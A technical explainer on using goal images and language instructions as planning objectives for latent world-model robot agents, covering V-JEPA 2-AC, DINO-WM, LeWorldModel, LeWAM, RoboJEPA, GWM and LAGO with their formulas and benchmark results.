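# Goal images and latent goals as objectives for world-model agents

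## How a picture becomes an objective for a planner

Goal-image planning gives a robot or simulated agent a task by supplying an image of the finished job. The agent predicts the results of various actions, compares each prediction with the image, and carries out the actions whose predicted result is closest. Nobody has to write a reward function for the task or demonstrate it. Recent versions compare the two scenes using a large vision network's representations instead of pixel by pixel, and much of the disagreement about the method concerns that comparison.

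An encoder network turns a camera image into a latent state, an array of numbers that represents the scene. The same encoder turns the goal image into the latent goal. A learned world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The planner then searches for actions that make the planning cost small. This cost is a single number, usually the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent goal.

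Suppose a latent state has only two numbers, the position of a cup along a table and how far a drawer is open. The cup is at 10 and the drawer is shut, so the state is (10, 0), and the goal image encodes to (30, 0). The world model predicts that pushing the cup right leads to (15, 0), which is 15 from the goal, and that pushing it left leads to (5, 0), which is 25 from the goal. The planner pushes right because that state is closer to the goal. Real latent states have tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers, and none of them has a label such as "cup position".

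### V-JEPA 2-AC, step by step

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta describe V-JEPA 2-AC ("AC" stands for "action-conditioned"), a planner of this kind for a table-top robot arm. They trained it in two stages.

Assran and colleagues first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and a second network learned to predict the latent states of the hidden parts from those of the visible parts. A model trained to predict latent states instead of pixels is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The argument for this design is that a network that predicts pixels has to model details nobody could predict, such as the exact place of each blade of grass in a field, while a network that predicts latent states can leave them out. The researchers then froze the encoder, meaning that its weights never changed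 again. The encoder's training therefore determined which differences between two scenes can count as distance from a goal, before anyone had a robot task in mind.

The frozen encoder divides a 256×256-pixel frame into a 16×16 grid of patches and produces 1,408 numbers for each patch. The latent state is therefore a 16×16×1408 array. It still describes the frame patch by patch, but it contains 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 colour values in the frame itself.

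In the second stage, the researchers trained a predictor, a transformer with about 300 million parameters, on recordings from Droid, a dataset of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. They dropped clips shorter than four seconds, which left under 62 hours. Each clip has sixteen frames, at four frames per second, and seven arm readings per frame: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. An action is the change in those readings from one frame to the next. The researchers trained the predictor to predict the latent state of the next frame from the frames, readings and actions so far. For an additional loss term, they fed the predictor's output back in as input for two steps, to make it more accurate when predicting several steps ahead.

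The recordings had no rewards, task labels or marks of success or failure, and they included failed attempts. The predictor therefore learned what tends to follow from an action. Only the goal image, supplied later, specifies what the arm should achieve.

At planning time the cost of a candidate sequence of actions is

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\ z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\ s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

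where

- $k$ is the present time step, $z_k$ the latent state of the current camera frame and $s_k$ the arm's seven readings;
- $z_g$ is the latent goal, the encoder's output for the goal image;
- $T$ is the horizon, the number of actions the planner looks ahead, and $\hat a_{1:T}$ is a candidate sequence of that many actions;
- $P(\hat a_{1:T};\ s_k, z_k)$ is the latent state that the predictor expects after the last of those actions;
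- the bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance: subtract one array from the other entry by entry, drop the minus signs and add everything up.

The formula uses only the predicted state at the end of the sequence. It takes the difference between patches at the same position in the prediction and the goal, so a goal photographed from another angle would have the cup in the wrong patch even if the cup stood exactly where it should.

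To find a cheap action the planner uses the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling. With the settings that Assran and colleagues chose, it goes like this:

1. Draw 800 candidates at random from bell curves centred on zero.
2. Run each through the predictor and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 10 cheapest, and shift and reshape the bell curves to fit them.
4. Draw again from the new curves. After 10 rounds, return their mean.

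The researchers capped each action at about 13 centimetres of hand movement because larger moves were rare in the training data. Choosing an action takes about 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds on a single graphics card. The same search with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes with a tenth as many samples. This speed difference is a large part of the practical case for predicting latent states.

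The arm then executes the first action, the camera takes a new frame and the search starts over. This is called model-predictive control. Each plan starts from a real observation, so earlier prediction errors do not pile up. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared replanning with executing a single plan without new observations, using a related planner. Replanning raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in a simulated maze, from 74% to 96% in a two-room task with a door, and from 86% to 90% on a block-pushing task.

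V-JEPA 2-AC used a horizon of one in these experiments, so it planned only one action at a time. Assran and colleagues found this sufficient because their tasks are "relatively greedy", meaning that each good action visibly reduces the distance to the goal. Moving a cup across the table is different because the hand must first go to the cup, which does little to make the scene match a picture of the cup at its destination. For pick-and-place, the researchers therefore supplied three pictures (the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination, the cup in place) and switched between them after 4 and then 10 steps. The arm succeeded in most trials, in two laboratories absent from the training data, but a person had already divided the task into ordered stages.

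Other planners square the differences. Zhou and colleagues use $\lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$, where $\hat z_T$ is the latent state predicted for the end of the plan, and take their encoder from DINOv2, a network pretrained on still images. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, write the mean-squared version out in full:

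$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\sum_{p,q} \left(\hat z_T[p,q] - z_g[p,q]\right)^2}{N \times D}$$

The index $p$ runs over the $N$ patches, and $q$ runs over the $D$ numbers within each patch. For the encoder used here, $N$ is 256 and $D$ is 1,280. The two formulas treat large errors differently. Under L1, ten entries that are each off by 1 add as much to the total as one entry that is off by 10. Under the squared version, the single large error adds ten times as much as the ten small ones combined. Both formulas weight every patch equally, so a patch of wall counts as much as the patch that holds the cup, and neither has a term that marks the cup as the object that matters.

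### Clicked pixels and relabelled failures

The planning loop is about a decade old. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, had ten robot arms make 50,000 random pushes in bins of assorted objects and trained a network to predict the video that a sequence of arm commands would produce. Their planner then sampled commands, kept the best, sampled again near them, executed one and replanned, much as V-JEPA 2-AC does. A user set the goal by clicking on a pixel, on a cup for instance, and marking where it should end up, and the planner maximised the predicted probability of the pixel getting there. Finn and Levine present needing no goal image as an advantage, and note that earlier systems with goal images had worked only on simple synthetic scenes or had not generalised to new objects. Assran and colleagues cite the work as a forerunner of their own visual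 goals, though its planning loop is a closer precedent than its way of specifying the goal.

*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) explains why planning fails when the cost is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the predicted frame and the goal image. The arm and its shadow cover so much of the frame that they dominate the cost, so the planner moves the arm to its position in the goal image and disregards the small object that the user wanted moved. Ebert, Finn and colleagues instead had the user mark pixels in the goal image and tracked only those. Another remedy is to compare latent states, which replaces colours with features from a network trained on a large amount of video. One can hope that these features give objects enough weight, but the arm is still in the frame, so this has to be tested by experiment.

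Work on learning from failure contributed the idea that any state an agent has reached can serve as a goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), the learning algorithm stores every step of an attempt at least twice, once with the original goal and again with one or more substitutes. The simplest substitute is the state in which the attempt ended. A robot arm that missed its target thus provides an example of how to reach the place where it ended up. The swap is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the world responds to them. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) builds on this technique, drawing the substitute goal from later in the same episode and recalculating the reward to match.

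Hindsight relabelling, applied to camera recordings, turns every later frame into a goal image for the frames before it. Assran and colleagues used this method to train Octo, the vision-language-action model they compared their own system with, using goal frames up to 20 steps ahead. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't need relabelling because its predictor takes no goal as input, but it relies on the same separation between how the world changes and what someone wants. The agent can always reach goals made from recordings, because it once did, and these goals include every accidental detail of the frame.

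### A picture among other kinds of goal

Users of a world model don't have to state goals as pictures. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard test in which a robot or simulated agent must bring a room or table top into a specified state. The paper lists five ways to specify that state.

| Goal type | What the agent receives | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Coordinates or full poses for the objects to be moved | May cover only some of the objects |
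| Image | A view of the scene in its goal state, or a video as an extension | Leaves open where unseen objects go; poor at conveying that one object belongs inside another |
| Language | A description, such as a chair to the right of a sofa | Several end states usually fit |
| Experience | Time spent in the environment while it is in its goal state | The agent has to build its own representation of what to restore |
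| Predicate | Formal conditions, such as on(plate1, table1) | Precise, but not a natural way for people to give instructions |

Batra and colleagues treat predicates as a common form in which a system could interpret the other types of goal, and they allow a neural network to check whether a predicate holds. By that standard, the visual foresight work had already used different types of goal from this list with a single approach. A clicked pixel with a destination is a geometric goal in the image plane. Ebert and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge, from a few photographs of success, whether a predicted frame showed the task done, and such a classifier is a learned predicate. A planner needs some function that scores a predicted state. Distance to an encoded photograph is convenient because the photograph is easy to take and the encoder already exists.

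### Too little and too much in the same photograph

A person who gives a goal will usually accept many outcomes. Batra and colleagues write $S^*$ for the set of acceptable end states and treat the goal specification as derived from that set and the starting state. The agent receives the specification but not the set. In what follows, the goal set means all the end states that would satisfy the person who gave the goal.

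Let $A$ be the set of end states that fit the specification as given. For a goal image and a latent planner, $A$ is roughly the set of scenes whose latent states lie very near $z_g$. A specification *under-specifies* when $A$ contains states outside $S^*$, so the agent can comply and still produce something the person would reject. It *over-specifies* when $S^*$ contains states outside $A$, so it rules out results the person would have accepted. A specification can have both faults.

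After breakfast, a robot's owner wants the milk in the fridge and the mug washed and in the cupboard. She gives the robot a photograph of the tidy kitchen from the evening before. It shows a bare counter, closed doors, a tea towel folded over the oven handle and three apples in a bowl. The towel now hangs on a hook, and someone has eaten an apple.

The photograph under-specifies the goal, because once the doors are shut, the image would be the same even with the milk in the cupboard and a dirty mug in the fridge. It also over-specifies the goal, because she would be happy with two apples and the towel on its hook, and neither matches the photograph. The planning cost makes this worse because it has no threshold at which the job counts as done, and a lower cost is always better. With the counter clear, moving the milk from the cupboard to the fridge would not reduce the cost, but folding the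 towel over the oven handle would. The missing apple adds to the cost whatever the robot does.

Batra and colleagues suggest using a video as the goal, with camera positions chosen to resolve ambiguities in a single view. A shot of the open fridge, for example, would show where the milk goes, but it would also show the leftovers on the shelf below, which have nothing to do with the goal. Each extra view rules out some unwanted outcomes but adds incidental detail, so it reduces under-specification at the risk of more over-specification.

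If the user supplies several photographs of *different* acceptable outcomes, whatever varies among them presumably does not matter. Ebert and colleagues based their classifier on this reasoning and intended it for tasks such as putting a fork to the right of a plate, wherever the plate is. This takes more effort from the user, and the classifier must first learn which kinds of variation people tend to ignore, using good and bad examples from many other tasks.

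### Beyond the visible end state

Even a photograph that matched the goal set exactly would leave out part of what the owner wants. She also wants no side effects, meaning unwanted changes that the task did not require. Some of these, such as a cracked plate at the bottom of the stack, are not visible in the final frame. Under Batra and colleagues' scoring, an agent earns nothing for a completed task unless it also passes a "do no harm" test on the rest of the scene. The task designer writes that test separately, since it does not follow from the goal image.

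She also cares about the route, order, force and timing by which the robot gets there. An image of the result may not show these, since a mug set down gently and a mug dropped the last two centimetres look alike a second later. Batra and colleagues explicitly take no position on the states an agent passes through on its way, and the planning cost of V-JEPA 2-AC has no term for them. Some planners sum a cost over every predicted step, as Ebert and colleagues did with pixel distance, but that cost still measures distance to the goal.

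The end state she would want also depends on context, the facts about the occasion. If the milk has gone off, it belongs in the sink, not the fridge. If a child is asleep in the next room, the mug can stay dirty until noon. The photograph doesn't account for either case because she took it the evening before, when neither had come up.

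## The case for goal images

Researchers who plan towards goal images want an agent that first learns how the world responds to its actions and then takes on tasks without retraining. In much of reinforcement learning, a person writes a reward for each task and the agent trains to collect it, so a new task needs a new reward and more training. A world model trained on unlabelled recordings avoids this. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the recordings cover the environment's behaviour well enough, whether the agent in them was close to expert or merely exploring. This is useful in robotics, where recordings are expensive, because even a fumbled grasp that would be a poor example to copy can teach the model what happens when a gripper closes too early.

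The same encoder processes the current frame and the goal image, so any state that a camera can show can serve as a goal. A system that takes instructions in words must also link those words to the scene. It usually learns this link from recordings paired with descriptions, and the link is likely to be weak for words that the descriptions rarely use. With goal images, switching a robot from lifting a cup to pushing a box requires only a new latent goal $z_g$, with the same world-model weights and the same planner search.

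Pictures are also good at specifying positions. In Push-T, a common simulated test, the agent has to push a T-shaped block to a particular place and angle. To describe that goal in words, someone would have to specify that the block goes 11 centimetres from the left edge, turned 37 degrees anticlockwise, and most people would need to measure to find that out. Similarly, one photograph of a laid table shows where every fork goes, while a description would need a phrase for each.

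The planning objective still has to match what the person wants, and it covers only how the final scene looks. The best-known proposal for agents of this type also allows for other requirements.

### LeCun's separate cost module

Yann LeCun, who introduced the joint-embedding predictive architecture, set out a design for a whole agent in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The world model in this design only predicts. A separate cost module scores the predicted states, and the agent looks for actions that lead to low scores. The total cost of a state $s$ is a weighted sum:

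$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are intrinsic costs, which the designers write and training never alters. LeCun compares them to pain and hunger. The $\mathrm{TC}_j$ belong to a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the agent can account for consequences beyond the end of its plan. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the current task.

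Distance to a goal image can be one term in such a sum. The kitchen's owner could then provide her photograph of the tidy room, while separate terms penalised hard impacts and spilled liquid. Those terms would apply to every task, and an engineer could change them without retraining the world model. On this view, leaving out the cracked plate is not a serious flaw in the photograph, because it was never meant to specify every requirement.

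Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2023 essay, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes allows that the architecture might lead to agents with good motives, but only if someone works out what to put in the cost module, and he argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable agent kind or obedient. Separating the cost from the world model locates the problem but does not solve it. LeCun has answered similar concerns in general terms, in interviews and online, saying he expects engineers to refine such guardrails step by step, much as they made jet engines reliable.

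Byrnes is concerned with very capable agents, but his point also applies to a kitchen robot. The numbers in a latent state have no labels, so a term that penalises broken plates needs a detector trained to recognise them from that state, and the detector can be wrong. Training one is still easier than writing an intrinsic cost for kindness, and a term for excessive gripper force could use a sensor reading directly. The separate module therefore looks useful for requirements that an engineer can measure, and much less useful for those that nobody can define.

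The planners discussed below implement little of LeCun's cost module. They minimise distance to the goal image and limit how far the arm may move in one step. One system also adds a small penalty for departing from a proposed plan. Their results are therefore evidence only about minimising distance to a goal image.

### V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in its training data. They collected no recordings there and did not train the model for the individual tasks. In each laboratory they ran 10 trials per task, changing details such as the object's location and the arm's starting pose. The visual input came from a single ordinary camera.

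The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other systems. One was Octo, a vision-language-action model that they had retrained to accept goal images. Octo imitates recorded behaviour and does not plan. The other was Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to predict the results of robot actions and used for planning in the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC. They ran the Cosmos comparison only in Lab 2.

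| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, Lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Reach while holding the cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Reach while holding the box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick and place the cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place the box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

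These are strong results for a model trained on so few hours of robot recordings. Octo had learned from more than a million recorded attempts before its retraining. But the sample is small, and a 65% success rate in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Oddly, the arm picked up the box and put it in the right place in 13 of 20 trials, but grasped it in only 5 of 20 when grasping was the whole task. Differences in starting positions and goal pictures may explain this discrepancy, which is another reason not to rely on any single figure.

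The pick-and-place figures also depend on the two sub-goal images, one for the grasp and one for the approach. The planner had 4 steps for the grasp, 10 for the approach and 4 for the final image, so someone had to estimate the length of each stage beforehand. The grasping and reaching tasks needed only one image.

The new laboratories also needed some preparation. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the camera image how directions in the image correspond to directions of arm movement, and the robot's base is often out of view. So Assran and colleagues tried various camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all their experiments.

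The trials show that planning with a latent world model can beat both imitation and planning with generated video when the goal is an image. Because all three systems received their goals as images, the trials do not show that an image is a better way to give the goal than a sentence.

### Smaller models in simulation

Other groups have since greatly reduced the resources the approach needs, mostly in simulation. DINO-WM, the planner by Zhou and colleagues, needs no further training for each task. Its pretrained encoder also avoids a failure called collapse. If the encoder and world model are trained together only to minimize prediction error, the encoder can give every frame the same latent state. Prediction is then perfect, but the distance between any scene and any goal is zero.

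Maes and colleagues found a simple way to train both networks together from raw pixels. Their system, LeWorldModel, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the squared error in predicting the next latent state, $Z$ is a batch of latent states, and $\lambda$ is a weight that they set to 0.1. The SIGReg term projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder when the values along them do not follow a bell curve. A batch of identical states has no spread at all, so collapse becomes expensive.

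LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It represents a frame with 192 numbers, compared with 360,448 for V-JEPA 2-AC, and completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. In tests on four simulated environments, LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing the block in Push-T and at bringing a two-jointed arm to a target. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in a three-dimensional scene, and it also did better at two-room navigation, the simplest of the four tasks. Maes and colleagues suggest that the two-room environment varies in too few ways to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve. They also report that planning remains limited to short horizons.

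*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert et al., 2026) adds a policy, a network that proposes actions directly, and trains it together with the encoder and the world model. The policy receives the latent goal and proposes a set of plans. The planner then adjusts each plan by gradient descent to lower its planning cost and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded in 93.5% of attempts on average, against 50.9% for LeWorldModel. The difference was especially large where the agent had to handle objects. On a task called Transport, LeWAM reached 83.3% and LeWorldModel 2.8%. LeWAM also produced about 32 times as many plans per second.

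The test conditions favoured goal images. In most of the tasks the goal was the frame 25 steps later in a recording, so it was known to be reachable from the starting point, and the agent had up to 50 steps to reach it. When Fu and colleagues moved the goal to 100 steps ahead on four of the tasks, average success was 46.2%, still well above LeWorldModel's 10.9%. The policy also received a measure of how many steps remained until the goal. This is available when the test is built from recordings, but a person who has only a photograph of a tidy kitchen wouldn't know it.

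In the cube task, an attempt succeeded only if both the cube and the arm ended up where the goal image showed them. A person who wants a cube moved doesn't usually care where the arm stops. A test like this measures how well an agent reproduces a picture, but it can't measure the downside of reproducing details nobody wanted.

Fu and colleagues also trained or adapted LeWAM separately for each task and each robot, so their results support the idea of one model for many tasks less than the number of environments suggests. On a physical robot, LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks. The robot had no goal image in those trials and ran the policy directly, having learned each task from demonstrations. The trials show that the network can control a real arm, but they are not evidence about goal images. Fu and colleagues note that DINO-WM and LeWorldModel were tested on control only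 in simulation.

### RoboJEPA: a single picture on a real arm

V-JEPA 2-AC left open whether a planner could pick up and place an object given only the final goal image. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested this with much larger models in *RoboJEPA*. They kept the encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets covering 12 robot platforms and 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The planner looked five steps ahead and executed two actions before replanning.

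Part of their argument for the method is that it improves predictably. They measured how far the predicted latent states were from the real ones on scenes absent from training, and found that the best error available for a given amount of computation $C$ follows

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants and $E$ is the error that remains however much computation goes into training. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models closely. The planner minimises the same kind of distance, so a better predictor ought to make a better planner, and in simulated kitchens it largely did. Simple reaching worked with modest models, while pushing an object needed about a hundred times as much training computation. Success at pushing meant only that the object had moved towards its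 target, however, which is a low bar. The fit also suggests that the largest models are already near the limit of what this body of data can teach them.

Zholus and colleagues tested each RoboJEPA model on a real Franka arm for 30 episodes per task, always with one final goal image and the same planner settings. For context, they also ran 50 episodes per task with two vision-language-action models, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, which received written instructions.

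| Task | RoboJEPA, 22 million | RoboJEPA, 8 billion | π₀-FAST | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 30% | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift and hold | 2% | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 17% | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The lifting result is the best evidence so far that an image can convey a goal when the robot hasn't learned the words for it. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π₀.₅ failed because the Droid recordings are mostly of picking and placing, and verbs such as "lift" are rare in them. A photograph of a cup in the air doesn't depend on the verb. But the models differed in more than the form of the goal. Those with written instructions had a final round of training on Droid alone and controlled the arm through a different interface, and Zholus and colleagues treat their figures as reference points, not as a direct comparison. The models with written instructions did better on pick-and-place,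 the task that the Droid recordings cover best.

Pick-and-place also improved least with model size. The best model on this task had 2 billion parameters and reached 31%. V-JEPA 2-AC had reached 65% and 80% with its sub-goal images. The set-ups differ too much to compare these figures directly, but the two extra images probably contributed a good deal to the earlier results.

This evidence comes from overlapping teams. LeCun co-authored V-JEPA 2, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, one of LeWorldModel's researchers also worked on LeWAM, and several of the V-JEPA 2 team worked on RoboJEPA. Trials by groups with no stake in the approach would be more informative than another simulated benchmark.

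### Someone has to supply the picture

A goal image shows an outcome that does not exist yet, so experimenters need a way to obtain the image beforehand. Fu and colleagues took later frames from recordings, and a simulator can render whatever state the researcher specifies. On the real arm, Zholus and colleagues had to stage the outcome by running a preset motion, placing the object by hand where the gripper could hold it, and recording the image. The robot then had to reproduce that scene. Sub-goals add to this work because each stage needs its own image.

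The owner of the kitchen could use a photograph from the evening before, when her kitchen was tidy. If she wants the furniture in an arrangement she has never tried, she has to move it, photograph it and move it back, which is more work than rearranging it herself. She could edit or generate a photograph instead, but it might show something the robot cannot reproduce.

Assran and colleagues accept that outside the laboratory people may find it more natural to give goals in another form, such as language. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which describes a different system also called LeWAM, lists the planner's need for a goal at the time of use as one of the things to improve. Supplying goal images takes the least work when the same outcome recurs. A packing line with a fixed camera might need only one photograph for a thousand identical boxes. In a household,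 people ask for new things every day, and making a suitable picture would often take longer than doing the task.

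## The case for stating goals in language

The owner of the kitchen can ask in words for the milk to go in the fridge, without first photographing it there. Assran and colleagues used only goal images, and they name aligning latent world models with language models as future work.

Language can also describe the range of outcomes a person would accept. "Put the mug in the cupboard" covers every shelf the mug could stand on and doesn't involve the towel or the apples. "Bring me something to drink from" covers every clean cup and glass in the house, which no single picture could do.

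A long job is also easier to divide into steps in words. V-JEPA 2-AC needed two extra images for pick-and-place, while writing "pick up the cup" and then "put it on the tray" takes a few seconds. A language model could probably write such steps too, although nobody has yet tried this with the three systems described below.

A sentence leaves details open, which helps with the cupboard but is a drawback when exact position matters, as in Push-T. A short request also omits much of what the owner expects. And a planner can't subtract a sentence from an array of visual features. One remedy is to make the predictions in a space that already contains language, and another is to translate the sentence into a latent goal without changing the rest of the planner.

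### Predicting inside a video-language space

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a world model from a network designed to search videos by text. The network's vision encoder turns a short clip into a latent state, and its readout compresses either a latent state or a sentence into a single list of numbers called an embedding. The network had already been trained on videos and their descriptions, so the embeddings of a clip and a sentence that describes it point in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues freeze the encoder and readout and train only a predictor, using robot recordings without written labels.

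The Grounded World Model (GWM) supplies the prediction when the planner scores a candidate motion:

1. A renderer draws the robot at five moments of the motion, alone on a black background. The current camera frame goes in front of these drawings, which makes a clip of six frames.
2. The encoder turns this clip into a latent state.
3. The predictor turns that into the latent state it expects for the real future clip, in which the objects move as well as the robot.
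4. The readout compresses the predicted latent state into an embedding. It also compresses the instruction, together with the current frame, into another embedding.
5. The planner compares the two embeddings and prefers the candidate whose embedding lies closest in direction to the instruction's.

In symbols, the planning cost of a candidate motion $a$ is

$$C(a) = -\big\langle\, B\big(P(E(o_t, R(a)))\big),\ B(\ell, E(o_t)) \,\big\rangle$$

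where $o_t$ is the current frame, $R(a)$ the rendered drawings, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor, $B$ the readout and $\ell$ the instruction. The angle brackets stand for the inner product. Both embeddings have length one, so the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The minus sign makes the best match the cheapest.

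The distance to a goal image would be zero for a perfect match, but no fixed cosine value indicates that the goal has been reached, so Li and colleagues use the cosine only to rank candidates. They also compute it on a clip of about three seconds instead of a single final frame. In principle, such a clip could show the milk going into the fridge, which a photograph of the closed door cannot.

GWM takes the link between words and scenes from the video-search network, so the robot recordings need no descriptions. This partly answers an argument for goal images, which is that a robot learns a word poorly if the descriptions in its training data rarely use it.

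### Twelve motions and 288 new instructions

Li and colleagues built a simulated table-top test called WISER to check whether this cost picks out the right outcome, separately from whether a robot has the skill to achieve it. Each scene contains four cubes and three printed pictures, and each instruction is to put one of the cubes on one of the pictures, which gives 12 tasks per scene. WISER covers 24 categories of general knowledge, such as food, animals and numbers, so there are 288 training tasks and 288 test tasks. The test tasks have new pictures, cube colours and descriptions but require the same 12 motions.

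The planner only has to choose among recorded motions. Once a second, it retrieves 12 candidates from the demonstrations by matching the arm's joint positions, and the cost function selects one. Choosing at random would solve about 8% of the tasks.

Planning with GWM solved 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the test tasks. Li and colleagues also trained ten vision-language-action models on the same 1,728 demonstrations. The models' average success rate fell from 90% on the training tasks to 22% on the test tasks. The best model reached 47% on the test tasks, and two scored 8%, no better than chance. The models still carried out the pick-and-place motions competently, but with the wrong cube or the wrong picture.

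Because all the systems had access to the 12 motions, the test isolates their ability to match words to objects. Li and colleagues suspect that training on robot data weakens the link between vision and language that these models inherit. Before robot training, the network underlying the best of the ten identified the right picture in 81% of the test cases, while the finished model moved the cube to the right picture in 51%. Identifying a picture is easier than moving a cube to it, so these figures do not establish that robot training caused the difference.

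WISER can't show whether the cost function would guide a search through motions that nobody has demonstrated, since the planner only had to choose from a given set of options. It also doesn't test the main appeal of stating goals in words, which is that one instruction can cover a whole set of acceptable outcomes, because each of its instructions had exactly one right answer. Nor does it include a planner that uses goal images for comparison.

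GWM also had some help in the headline comparison. A script split each instruction into a picking part and a placing part, and the planner switched between them when the gripper held a cube. With whole instructions, planning with GWM solved 73% of the test tasks, still far more than the 47% solved by the best vision-language-action model. Splitting the instructions lowered that model's score to 30%.

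Li and colleagues tested search separately, with a version of GWM trained on real robot data. They used the cross-entropy method to search for a point on a table that matched an instruction to point at one of four photographs, and it found the right photograph each time. In a pushing test, which also required contact with the right cube, it succeeded about half the time.

### The readout decides what the words mean

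A wrong choice on WISER could come from a bad prediction or from a bad match between the prediction and the sentence. To separate the two, Li and colleagues ran each candidate in the simulator and replaced the predicted latent states with the real ones. Any remaining failure had to come from the embedding model or the limits of the 12 candidates. They then repeated the test with other embedding models.

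| Embedding model, with perfect predictions | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 93% |
| WeMM-Embedding, 9 billion parameters | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion parameters | 33% |
| Perception Encoder, trained to match images with captions | 0% |

Success fell from 93% to 33% with a smaller model from the same family, although the scenes, instructions, candidates and their real outcomes stayed the same. In this kind of planner, an instruction means whatever the readout scores highly. If the readout matches "the landmark" to the wrong picture, a better world model will only make the robot more reliable at putting the cube on that picture.

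Even the model with the best score has gaps of this sort. In a later simulated test, GWM selected a banana from one of the two camera views in all five trials when told to pick up "the fruit", but in none of five when told to pick up "the yellow object". The banana was small and in shadow from that side. When told to open the drawer of the smallest of three cabinets, the planner chose the middle-sized one, which scored 0.022 higher. A person would consider both instructions simple, and a robot's owner could not tell in advance which phrasings would fail.

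### The same candidates, with words or with a picture

The banana was part of a test with 14 instructions, ten for picking up an object and four for placing one, each tried five times. For each decision, a program proposed 16 candidate motions using only the shapes in the scene, not the instruction. Li and colleagues used the GWM cost to choose the object, and a separate grasping network chose how to grip it. They gave V-JEPA 2-AC the same 16 candidates, with a goal image for each task.

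Planning with GWM succeeded in all 70 trials, and planning with V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 25. The details suggest that V-JEPA 2-AC failed because of its predictions or its latent distance, not because its goals were images. Each goal image was the last frame of a successful motion towards the target object, so it contained the information the model needed and showed an outcome the robot could reach. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in all 15 trials with the bowl and all 10 with the green bin, but in none of the others, which suggests that it favoured the same objects whichever image it received. The test also used a single scene, and the researchers chose the camera after inspecting both views. From the other camera, GWM succeeded in 65 trials, and all five failures were on "the yellow object".

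On a real Franka arm, the same system completed 55 of 60 picking and placing steps. The instructions included picking up the tool used to clean shoes and placing something in the container made of paper. TiPToP, a planner that uses a large vision-language model from Google to identify objects, completed 52. GWM's result is strong evidence that a world model can select the right object from an ordinary description, in an unfamiliar scene and without retraining. Other software still determined how the robot moved.

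### LAGO: a series of sub-goals from one instruction

A planner can also keep its visual latent space and translate the instruction into latent goals. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called LAGO. It uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, as DINO-WM does, and a single predictor with two modes. Given an action, the predictor outputs the next latent state. Given an instruction and a completion value $\rho$ between 0 and 1, it outputs the latent state the scene should have reached when that fraction of the job is done.

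The predictor learns to produce these sub-goals from 10,000 expert demonstrations with written instructions, and it doesn't need to know which actions the expert took. For each training example, the algorithm picks a frame $j$ and a later frame $k$ from a demonstration of $G$ frames, numbered from 0, and computes

$$\rho = \frac{k - j}{G - 1 - j}$$

In a demonstration of 41 frames, frame 10 is a quarter of the way from frame 0 to the end, so $\rho$ is 0.25. The predictor receives the latent state of frame $j$, the instruction, and $\rho$, and learns to output the latent state of frame $k$. It learns the effects of actions from separate recordings, using the same squared-error loss.

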